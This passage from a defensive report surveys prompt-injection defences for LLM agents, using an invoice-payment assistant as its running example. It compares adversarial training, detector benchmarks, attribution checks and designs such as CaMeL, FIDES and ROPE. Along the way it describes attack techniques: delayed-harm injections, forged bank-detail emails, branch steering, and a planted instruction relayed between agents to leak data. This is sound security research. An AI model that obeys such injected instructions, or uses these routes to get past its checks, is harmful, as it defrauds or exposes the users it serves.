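PIPETTE attacks only the original model, so it cannot find weaknesses that appear after training. In each round of training, the system in *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for attacks that still work against the latest model, then trains the model on them.

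The CODEL paper focuses particularly on attacks that blend into ordinary work. It reports that rewriting 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the agent would take several reasonable steps before doing anything harmful raised their success rate against Meta-SecAlign from 6.2% to 20.8%, with the attacker's goal and the position of the injection unchanged. CODEL's search therefore favours attacks with a long delay between the agent reading the injection and departing from its task. During training, the model loses eight points if the attack succeeds and gains two for refusing it. It also gains or loses points according to its progress on the user's task, because otherwise it could score well by doing nothing.

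Over ten rounds of training with changing attacks, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. When Yang and colleagues kept the attacks fixed, the rate fell faster, to below 5% within three rounds, but the model then had little left to learn from them. In the final AgentDojo test, attacks succeeded on 36.4% of attacked tasks for the original Qwen2.5-7B, 9.7% after training on the fixed set and 4.2% after the full process with changing attacks.

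It is hard to say whether CODEL is better than PIPETTE. Yang and colleagues trained their model on AgentDojo tasks and built or took most of their further tests from AgentDojo. He and colleagues trained on a separate benchmark, which is a stricter test of whether the defence carries over to new work, but their attacks did not specifically aim for delayed harm. Since fraudulent invoices are likely to resemble ordinary ones, the company would want evidence that the defence handles both new work and delayed harm.

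### What developers' figures measure

Most companies will rent a model rather than train one, so they have to judge the developers' own claims. In September 2026 OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is a reason to prefer the newer model, but it doesn't measure how often an email could still redirect a company's assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that, in its alignment tests, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and the same caution applies to injection.

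How often a model fails can depend on how the attack reaches it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. The failure rate for tools and outside content is the relevant one for the invoice assistant.

The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

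$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If attempts were independent, an attack that works once in a thousand attempts would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in 800. Real attempts aren't independent, but the success rate for a single attempt is still clearly a different measurement from the chance of at least one success in 800.

Attack success rates for the undefended Qwen3.6-27B vary widely between tests on the same benchmark. He et al. measured an average of 17.7% for five fixed attacks, and 70% for a search with up to 248 attempts on their 40 hard tasks. In the SecPO tests, Chen et al. measured 81.3% with up to 800 attempts, a stronger attacking model and a different set of tasks. If one developer published the lowest of these figures and another published the highest, their products would appear to differ greatly in security, even though both used the same model.

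A shared benchmark doesn't fully solve this. On DTaP, Chen and colleagues compare 7.6% for their own model with 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 8.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both older models. But each model ran inside different agent software, which can affect what the model reads and which actions it can take. Published results also differ in whether filters and approval steps were active. A low rate measured with every safeguard on might come mostly from the safeguards, and a company that used the model without them would lose that protection.

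The company should therefore ask a developer how often adaptive attacks through tool results succeed, how many attempts the attacker made, which safeguards were in use, and what share of ordinary tasks the agent completed under the same conditions. The success rate may still differ from the risk to the company's own mailbox. In the PIPETTE tests, the attacker could see every tool call the agent made and adjust the next attempt. A thief emailing the accounts department would usually see only whether the money arrived, but could keep sending invoices for months.

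## Filtering what the model reads and checking what it proposes to do

Some attacks still work after training, so a company can add checks in the software around the model. The invoice assistant's loop has four places for them.

A filter on incoming content checks each supplier's email as it arrives, so it can hold back a suspicious one without interrupting anyone's task. But the filter has no information about what the clerk will ask for, and it doesn't check text that arrives by other routes, such as contracts and the assistant's own notes.

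A filter on tool results covers those routes, because everything the assistant fetches passes through the same software. The developers can also give the filter the clerk's request to compare with the fetched text, although most classifiers cannot use it. The filter still has to classify the text before anyone knows what the assistant will do with it.

A check on the proposed action runs after the model chooses a tool call and before the software executes it. It can compare the call with the clerk's request, however the injection is worded. It usually cannot tell whether the account number in the call is correct, and it misses harm that needs no tool call, such as a misleading summary.

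A filter on outgoing data examines answers, links and messages before they leave the system. It can remove links to unknown servers or stop text that contains contract prices. It doesn't prevent a wrong payment, and data can leave in a form the filter doesn't recognise. The EchoLeak attack, for example, got past Microsoft's rule for removing outside links.

LlamaFirewall, a free toolkit from Meta, covers several of these places. The Hacker News' *Meta Launches LlamaFirewall Framework* (2025) lists three components: one scans text for injections and jailbreaks, one inspects the agent's reasoning for signs of a hijacked goal, and one checks code the agent writes. By contrast, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* reports that most guardrail models work only on an agent's inputs and outputs, not on the steps in between.

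### A trained classifier

LlamaFirewall scans text with Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that labels it "benign" or "malicious". The classifier is tiny for a language model and takes about a tenth of a second to check 512 tokens. That is the most it can read at once, so the software has to split longer text into segments. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, published with the larger of the classifier's two versions, describes training data that mixed harmless web text and user prompts with known attacks. An extra penalty during training reduces false alarms on unfamiliar text.

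The "malicious" label applies only to text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped a separate label for other injections because it was too broad to be useful. A fraudulent invoice that says "we have changed banks" can therefore fall outside the filter's scope, because it doesn't try to override anything. Filters also do little better than chance on emails that merely claim authority.

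In Meta's own test, Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of direct jailbreaks in English while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) instead tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents fetch. Agent benchmarks come with the correct tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls with no model and no attack, and any alarm on the results was false. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again, and counted an output as injected if it had changed. The table shows the share of injections that three of the detectors caught when Liu set each to flag 1% of harmless texts. τ-bench simulates customer service, and BIPIA consists of emails, tables and programming questions.

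| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which probably explains its score on that benchmark. Horizon-Labs's training data doesn't overlap with any of the three benchmarks, but its developers trained it on text in the form that agents receive. A buyer who compared these products on BIPIA alone would have picked the one that misses nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo. All of these attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapts to the detector would evade it more often.

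False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that raised many on AgentDojo also tended to raise many on τ-bench. At its normal setting, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, including a message confirming a password change. Because a task usually needs several outputs, dropping the flagged ones would have stopped 59.8% of tasks. Another detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs. The invoice assistant's developers should therefore test any detector on their own past emails, contract lookups and accounting confirmations before buying it. They should include some messages about security, such as a bank's fraud warnings, because *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that detectors can rate harmless text as almost certainly an injection when it contains security vocabulary.

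### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when injections are rare. Suppose a large company's agents read 100,000 documents a day, of which 100 carry injections, and its filter catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. The filter catches 95 injections and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless documents, which is 999. The chance that an alarm is real is

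$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9%.

If the company automatically blocks every flagged document, it loses 999 genuine ones a day to stop 95 injections. In an accounts department, many of those would be unpaid invoices. The company can avoid this loss with quarantine, where a person checks each flagged document before an agent can read it. At two minutes each, checking 1,094 documents takes about 36 hours a day, or the full working day of about five people. If the company only logs the alarms, work isn't interrupted, but all 100 injections reach the model.

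Logs are still useful for detecting changes. If attackers started sending 1,000 injections a day, alarms would rise from 1,094 to 1,940, and about half of them would be real.

The sensible response to an alarm depends on what the document could lead to. The company could quarantine flagged documents that can influence a payment, and log alarms on documents that could at worst lead to a poor draft. Automatic blocking needs a much stricter setting. For even half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the filter would have to flag no more than about one harmless document in a thousand. At its normal setting, Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on τ-bench's 1,533 harmless outputs, but it caught at most 57.9% of the injections.

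### Passing on only the fields the task needs

A filter can also work without judging whether a text is malicious. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), Yu, Cheng and Liu start from the observation that tools return far more than an agent needs. An agent that needs an email address may fetch a whole contact record, including a comments field where someone could hide an instruction.

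When the agent chooses a tool, their software first prompts a language model to specify what data the agent expects from the call, in what format and within what logical limits. After the tool runs, a model extracts only the data that fits this specification and discards the rest. For an invoice, this might leave an amount, a date and an account number.

This doesn't help when the task needs a long passage, such as an email to summarise. In these cases the software gives the passage to a model and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. If it does, the software has the model remove the words that triggered the call.

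On AgentDojo, the strongest of three fixed attacks succeeded 22% to 30% of the time on three models without a defence, and at most 0.53% of the time with both steps on. However, with no attack present, the defence reduced the share of tasks Qwen3-32B completed from 83.5% to 45.4%. Much of the loss came from the second step, which often mistook ordinary content for a trigger. With field extraction alone, the same model completed 63.9% of tasks, and the average attack success rate was 0.77%. For invoices, which consist mostly of fields, extraction alone looks like the better choice.

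### Testing what caused an action

A different kind of check asks why the agent wants to make a particular tool call. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, define the influence of fetched text on a call $c$ as

$$\mathrm{CE}(c) = \log p(c) - \log p^{(0)}(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability that the agent makes the call after reading the text as it arrived. $p^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability after reading an ideal version with the same facts but no power to steer the agent. A large difference means that the text, rather than the user's request, is driving the call.

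Nobody can produce the ideal version exactly, and commercial models often don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the test. Before each call is executed, it reruns the agent from the same point, with the same past actions but a toned-down copy of everything fetched. A second model makes this copy by turning structured data into plain prose and commands into reports. For example, an order to send a document becomes a statement that the text contains a request to send it. If the agent proposes an equivalent call again, the software executes the original. Otherwise it blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

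Suppose a supplier's email tells the invoice assistant to open a competitor's contract. In the second run, the email only reports that someone wants the contract opened. The clerk's request gives no reason to open it, so the assistant should no longer make that call. It should still make the call to prepare the supplier's payment, because the clerk asked for it.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar test each time a tool returns something, varying both the fetched text and the user's request. In some runs, it replaces the request with a fixed question about whether the text is trying to control the agent, and uses the answers to identify suspicious passages. It then removes those passages and runs the agent again. The main alarm goes off only if removing them eliminates both the pending action, with the user's request still in place, and the action that the fixed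 question brought out. Two further alarms check for influence that builds up over several steps or takes effect later.

After an alarm, AgentSentry removes the suspicious passages and lets the agent continue. In one test, an agent arranging a lunch came across a calendar entry containing instructions to read and forward the user's unread email. AgentSentry blocked the call to read the email, and the agent went on to create the lunch event. On AgentDojo's office tasks, agents completed 92.3% of attacked tasks when they could continue this way, and 55.4% when an alarm ended the task.

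The table gives AgentDojo results before and after adding each defence. The parsing rows show results under the strongest attack, and the other rows show averages across several fixed attacks. The Prompt Guard row comes from the AttriGuard tests.

| Defence and model | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 9.6% | 57.6% → 40.2% | 42.7% → 34.6% |
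| Parsing (both steps), gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% → 0.5% | 61.9% → 48.5% | 56.3% → 52.4% |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4% | 42.7% → 52.3% |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0% | 59.8% → 54.4% | 47.7% → 48.0% |
| AgentSentry, GPT-4o | 26.2% → 0% | 78.4% → 76.3% | 50.4% → 74.1% |
| AgentSentry, Qwen3-Max | 33.2% → 0% | 85.6% → 80.4% | 57.7% → 82.5% |

The large loss of utility with Prompt Guard is hard to reconcile with Liu's finding that the 86M version would stop only 2.1% of AgentDojo tasks. The two teams may have used different versions or settings.

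The attack success rates of zero should also be read with some caution. When Zhang and colleagues tested AttriGuard themselves, on other models and a partly different set of attacks, the average attack success rate was between 1.5% and 7.3%. AttriGuard also intervened wrongly in more than a fifth of harmless tasks, compared with 2% to 5% for AgentSentry. AgentSentry's rate of zero is based on 949 attacks per model, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.39% for attacks of the same kind. In longer tasks designed to strain AgentSentry, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

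Both checks also take time. AttriGuard roughly tripled the time per task, to between 32 and 41 seconds, and AgentSentry roughly doubled it. The extra time would hardly matter for a weekly payment run, but it might for a chatbot with a customer waiting.

False facts are a problem for all three designs. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a payment to a doctor, but someone has planted a false address for that doctor. The address has the right format, and the payment is what the user wanted. He, Zhu and colleagues excluded from their tests the cases where the user lets outside text fully determine an action or a critical detail. Zhang and colleagues built attacks against AgentSentry, and 19 of them worked on an undefended agent. Two of those also got past AgentSentry, and both supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact. The company therefore has to check account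 numbers against a record that an invoice can't change.

### What the Defense Trilemma rules out

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that one kind of filter can never be perfect. Let $X$ be the space of all possible prompts, and let $f(x)$ score how unsafe the model's behaviour is on prompt $x$. A prompt is safe if $f(x)$ is below a threshold $\tau$. The defence is a wrapper $D$ that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. The theorem makes these assumptions:

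- $X$ is connected, meaning that it doesn't fall into separate pieces, and distinct prompts have separate neighbourhoods (mathematicians call such a space Hausdorff);
- $f$ is continuous, so small changes to a prompt change the score only slightly, and both safe and unsafe prompts exist;
- $D$ is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites;
- $D$ preserves utility, meaning that $D(x) = x$ for every safe prompt.

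The conclusion is that $D$ can't be complete: $f(D(x)) < \tau$ can't hold for every $x$.

The proof uses a sequence of safe prompts that approaches a prompt $z$ on the boundary of the safe region. This boundary exists because the space is connected. $D$ leaves each safe prompt unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves $z$ unchanged. The score at $z$ is exactly $\tau$, which isn't below the threshold, so the defence fails there.

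This guaranteed failure may be harmless, since $z$ is only a borderline case. Bhatt and colleagues also prove that a region of clearly unsafe prompts can remain unsafe after the defence rewrites them, but only where the score rises steeply enough compared with the defence's ability to lower it.

The assumption of continuity excludes most of the filters described above. Suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, with $f(x) = x$ and $\tau = 0.5$. A wrapper that leaves prompts below 0.5 unchanged and sends the rest to 0 is both complete and utility-preserving. It is discontinuous, as is any filter that blocks a text once its score crosses a threshold. Bhatt and colleagues mention input classifiers as an example of a wrapper, but their stated scope excludes discrete classifiers and systems that may reject an input. It also excludes training, changes to the model's architecture, filters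 on outputs, combinations of defences and human review. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Prompt Guard or AttriGuard must fail, although experiments show that both sometimes do.

Real prompts are also strings of separate symbols, not points in a connected space. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove that a complete, utility-preserving wrapper must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces every suspicious email with the same warning does this, so the requirement is hardly an obstacle. Because the warning replaces the email, the company should keep the original somewhere the assistant can't read it, or nobody will be able to investigate the attack afterwards.

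## Designing the system so that injected text cannot choose the actions

Some attacks still work despite training and filters, so a designer can instead assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and use ordinary software to limit what the model can then do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) requires that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's answers shouldn't cause harm elsewhere either, for example through a link that leaks data. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, Google, IBM and elsewhere, think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to meet this standard with current language models, so each of their six designs gives up some flexibility.

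### Six patterns

The most restrictive pattern is the action selector. The model chooses an action from a fixed list in response to a request, and the action's output never goes back to the model. A customer service chatbot could work this way, with actions such as fetching a link to the customer's last order.

In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the model plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add another call or change the address, but it can change the body of the email.

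Map-reduce gives each outside document to its own isolated model, which can return only something narrow, such as yes or no. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that searches files for this month's invoices and emails them to an accounting department. A separate model checks whether each file is an invoice, and a later step collects the matches. Injected text can cause a file to be wrongly counted as an invoice, but the file's author could get the same result by writing an invoice.

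*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, so the privileged model can call a tool to display "summary 1" to the user without seeing its contents. Ordinary software fills in the value when it executes the call. The code-then-execute pattern extends this by having the privileged model write a complete program.

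Context minimisation guards against instructions injected in the user's own text. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and adds instructions to offer a large discount. The software has the model turn the customer's message into a database query, then deletes the message before the model writes its answer.

| Pattern | What injected text can still change | Suitable work | Main cost |
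|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Nothing, if it arrives in a tool result | A fixed menu of requests | The model can't use what it fetches |
| Plan-then-execute | The contents of planned calls | Tasks with predictable steps | The agent can't react to what it finds |
| Map-reduce | The verdict on its own document | Sorting many documents | One model call per document, and no comparison between documents |
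| Dual LLM | The values in the variables | Moving text between tools | Two models, and software to connect them |
| Code-then-execute | Those values, and which branch of the program runs | Tasks with many steps | A model that can write reliable programs |
| Context minimisation | Whatever happens before the deletion | Answering from a database | The model loses earlier parts of the conversation |

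The invoice assistant has to read an email, look up a contract, compare the two and prepare a payment, so code-then-execute suits it best.

### CaMeL and one invoice

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it fixes a flaw in the dual-LLM pattern. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, using the address in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract that address. If an attacker has planted instructions in the notes, the model may return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the document there without detecting the error.

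CaMeL keeps the two models and adds an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software that runs the privileged model's program one step at a time. The program is in a restricted version of Python. For the clerk's weekly request, it might look like this:

```
for email in get_invoice_emails(since="Monday"):
    invoice = ask_reader("Extract these fields", email,
                         fields=["supplier", "amount", "account"])
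    contract = get_contract(invoice.supplier)
    if invoice.amount <= contract.maximum:
        prepare_payment(invoice.supplier, invoice.amount, invoice.account)
```

The privileged model writes this program from the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, before the software opens any email. `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model. As the program runs, the interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a system that builds on CaMeL, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values also depends on their sources. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their tags to a policy, a short function that returns "allow" or "deny".

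Suppose one email tells the assistant to send a competitor's contract to an outside address. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it can only fill in three fields, and the program has no step that sends a contract to anyone. The worst the model can do is return false values. If it names the wrong supplier, the program will check the amount against the wrong contract, which could determine whether the program prepares a payment. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this branch steering. Outside text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

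Suppose a thief, posing as a supplier, emails to say that the supplier has changed banks. The quarantined model correctly copies the new account number, and the interpreter tags it as coming from the email. The policy then determines whether the program can call `prepare_payment` with that number. If the policy requires an account number from the company's own verified supplier record, the interpreter blocks the call or prompts the clerk to confirm it. If the policy checks only that the supplier is known, the thief gets the money even though CaMeL worked as designed.

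A better program would look up the account number in the verified record and never use the one in the email. The email could still influence which supplier the company pays, but not which account the money goes to for that supplier. A supplier that really had changed banks would have to wait until someone checked the change and updated the record.

### What CaMeL costs

Published figures for CaMeL on AgentDojo differ widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that it originally completed 67% of tasks under a strict policy. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, ran it with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Without a defence, 30.7% of attacks succeeded and the model completed 63.5% of ordinary tasks. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the model completed only 30.0% of ordinary tasks and used about seven times as many tokens.

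Some of the loss comes from the planning and some from the policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss from planning by running CaMeL with no policies on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Models that are better at programming evidently lose less from having to plan without seeing the data. Developers also have to document the exact format of every tool's output, since the model must write code to process output it hasn't seen. The policies can cause a further loss just as large. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching them on halves CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

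The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, says that prompt injection is "not fully solved". Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and users who are asked for approval too often may start agreeing to everything. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence that didn't simply add more AI, but he was nervous about any design that requires end users to think about security policies. In an accounts department, the developers could write the policies instead, because the tools and the kinds of payment rarely change.

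### Information-flow control in FIDES

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control. Microsoft's FIDES applies the same idea to an agent that still chooses its tool calls one at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a label with two parts. The integrity part $i$ is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality part $S$ is the set of people allowed to read the data. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

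$$(i_1, S_1) \sqcup (i_2, S_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\; S_1 \cap S_2)$$

where $i_1 \sqcup i_2$ is T only if both parts are T. Suppose a contract is trusted and open to the accounts and legal teams, while an email is untrusted and open to the accounts team and the supplier. A note that draws on both is untrusted, and only the accounts team may read it.

The system checks two rules before a tool call:

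- A consequential call may go ahead only if the call and its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data to a set of recipients $R$ may go ahead only if $R \subseteq S$, so that every recipient is allowed to read the data.

The first rule stops the assistant from preparing a payment based on an email, and the second stops it from sending the note to the supplier.

The first rule would block nearly everything an ordinary agent does. Nobody can trace exactly which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so the output must carry the combined label of everything the model has read. Once the agent had read one email, every later tool call would count as untrusted.

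FIDES avoids this by hiding data selectively. When a tool result contains a field that would lower the label of the context, the software stores the field in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Other fields stay visible. The model can pass a variable to another tool, have a quarantined model process it, or open it and work under the resulting restrictions. A policy can also set different rules for each argument of a tool call, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing the body to come from a web search.

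Sometimes the planning model needs information from untrusted text before it can continue, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no, and a policy can let the planning model receive that one bit. One bit can hardly carry an injected instruction, but it can be false. If the question is whether an invoice matches its contract, a false yes may be enough to get a thief's invoice paid.

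Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without this yes-or-no feature. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules off, and none against FIDES with its rules on. On average across the benchmark's four groups of tasks, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without the rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the same rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

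FIDES was supposed to block many of the tasks it failed. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the first rule forbids, although a real user might legitimately want it.

### ROPE's rules for each task

A fixed plan also fails when the agent can't know the steps in advance. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require an agent to change its plan as it works, and CaMeL completed none of them. Three members of the ROPE team also helped build AgentDyn, but the result is plausible because a program written beforehand can't take a step that its author didn't foresee.

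ROPE lets the agent read everything and choose its own steps, and checks only the arguments that could do harm. The developers first list these sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, and give each a default rule about where its value may come from. For each task, a separate model called the router reads the user's request and adjusts the rules. It never sees an email or any other untrusted tool output. A rule can accept values from three trusted origins:

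- the user's request and verified identity;
- content from an authenticated source that the user named, such as an email from a particular address;
- protected fields in the user's own records, such as a log of past payments.

When the agent proposes a payment, ordinary software checks whether the exact account number appears in a source that the rule accepts. If the rule for the invoice assistant is "own records only", the check will refuse a payment to the new account even if a forged change of bank details misleads the agent into proposing it. Rewording the email makes no difference, because the check doesn't depend on the wording. But if the clerk had asked the assistant to pay the account given in Alice's email, the router could accept a number from Alice's authenticated address. A thief who had broken into Alice's mailbox could then send an account number that passes the check.

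With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, ROPE cut the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%. The agent completed 36.7% of ordinary tasks with ROPE, compared with 46.7% without a defence and 18.3% with DRIFT, the best of the other defences with low attack success. Attacks optimised against each defence hardly affected ROPE, but they raised the success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% with another model, Qwen3-235B.

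In one task that ROPE blocked, which closely resembles the invoice assistant's, a user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it following the instructions in it. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE refused the payment. The refusal inconveniences the user, but ROPE could not distinguish the genuine number from one substituted by an attacker. Of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had blocked a call, 83 were of this kind.

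### AgentSys and its workers

Wen and colleagues designed AgentSys, which isolates outside text without a fixed plan or labels. The main agent receives only the fields it specified in advance, as in the field extraction that Yu and colleagues tested. A temporary worker agent extracts these fields in a separate context, which the system then discards. The worker can call further tools if it needs more information. When the worker tries to change something, another model checks the attempt against the user's request, without access to the raw text.

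Wen and colleagues designed it this way because an injection stays in an ordinary agent's context and can influence every later decision. In attacks on undefended agents over four tool calls, injections succeeded 60.5% of the time when they arrived after the first call and 5.9% of the time when they arrived after the third.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to 0.8%. The agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than without a defence, perhaps because the main agent's context was shorter. Isolation alone, without the checking model or the step that removes suspicious text, cut the attack success rate to 2.2%.

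AgentSys does not guarantee protection, however. An attacker can put a sentence addressed to the main agent in a field meant for a supplier's name, and the main agent will read it. The checking model also reviews only the workers' calls, so the main agent can make a payment without an independent check. When an attacking model repeatedly refined its injections, the attack success rate rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% on banking tasks.

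### Where the guarantees stop

CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE can guarantee that software will apply a rule however an attacker words the email, but not that the rule is right. ROPE's router is a language model, so it can write a bad rule. The attack success rate was 0.3% with Claude Opus 4.8, the router used in the main tests, and rose to as much as 5.8% with cheaper routers. Forbidding the router to loosen any default reduced the rate to zero for every router tested, but with the cheaper routers the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of ordinary tasks.

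Attacks can also cause harm through actions and outputs that the rules don't restrict. Across all of ROPE's tests with fixed attacks, 51 attacks succeeded. In 23 of them, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel to the user without making any harmful tool call. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague whom the user had named. FIDES has the same gap, since instructions in an email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Similarly, the invoice assistant could tell the clerk that an invoice matches its contract when it doesn't, and the approval step would also fail if the clerk believed this and approved the payment.

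Confidentiality guarantees have narrower gaps. FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but an observer might still infer something from the order of the agent's tool calls. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL's tracking of program branches. When a secret value decides whether a line runs, CaMeL marks the variable that the line changes as secret only if the line runs. Otherwise the variable keeps its public tag, even though its unchanged value also reveals the secret. An attacker can't write CaMeL's program, so this matters only if the program happens to contain such a branch.

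Garby and colleagues closed this kind of gap by designing LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proving in the Lean proof checker that its labels track such flows. Their agent kept its own checks on and still performed as well on banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies turned off. Of 1,296 attacks on the agent, 2 succeeded.

A larger weakness appears when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added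 an email to the attacker. The team's fix sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Across five models, this cut the average attack success rate to zero, compared with 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 12.9% without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the attacks were fixed. A company that splits its invoice assistant into reader, checker and payer agents should therefore protect the messages between the agents as well as each agent.

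### Comparing the designs

The table shows results before and after adding each defence. The benchmarks and models differ, so the rows give only a rough comparison.

| Design and test | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks | Extra running cost | What the developers must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo | 63.5% → 30.0% | 30.7% → 0% | About 7 times the tokens | Policies for tools, and the format of each tool's output |
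| FIDES, GPT-4o on AgentDojo | 84% → 50% | 152 → 0 | Extra calls to read hidden text | Labels for data sources, and policies for tools |
| ROPE, GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn | 46.7% → 36.7% | 49.6% → 0.3% | One router call per task | A list of sensitive arguments, authenticated senders and protected records |
| AgentSys, GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo | 63.5% → 64.4% | 30.7% → 0.8% | About 4 times the tokens | Little, since a model sorts the tools into those that change things and those that don't |

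AgentSys may offer the best trade-off for an agent that sorts messages or drafts replies. For payments, its low attack success rate is less reassuring than ROPE's, because it depends on models also resisting attacks that nobody has tried yet. ROPE's check on the account number depends instead on authenticated senders, clean records and a complete list of sensitive arguments, all of which a company can inspect.

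The invoice assistant may not need a planning model for its main job. Kim and colleagues place workflows that developers fix in advance between simple chatbots and agents that plan for themselves. These workflows are less flexible than such agents but also less exposed to hijacking. The weekly payment run follows the same steps every time, so the developers could write the program once, use a model only to extract fields from the emails, and take account numbers from the verified record. This would avoid the tasks that CaMeL fails because of bad planning, and the system would not need to generate a new plan each week. The company could then keep a more flexible agent for the clerk's unusual questions, without giving it the tool that prepares payments.

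## Deciding which requests in outside text to act on

A supplier emails the accounts department to say that it credited the company twice for some returned goods, and that the head of purchasing has approved a refund of €600. The assistant should prepare the refund if this is true, but the same email is an attack if it is false.

Ignoring every request in outside text would stop the fraud, but it would also stop a lot of legitimate work. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks that an agent can complete only by following at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page asking the customer to log in first. With no attack present, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of these tasks without a defence, 10.0% with the PIGuard filter and none with ProtectAI's. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to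 do what Alice asked in her email, which the agent cannot do if it treats the email purely as data.

### Contextual integrity

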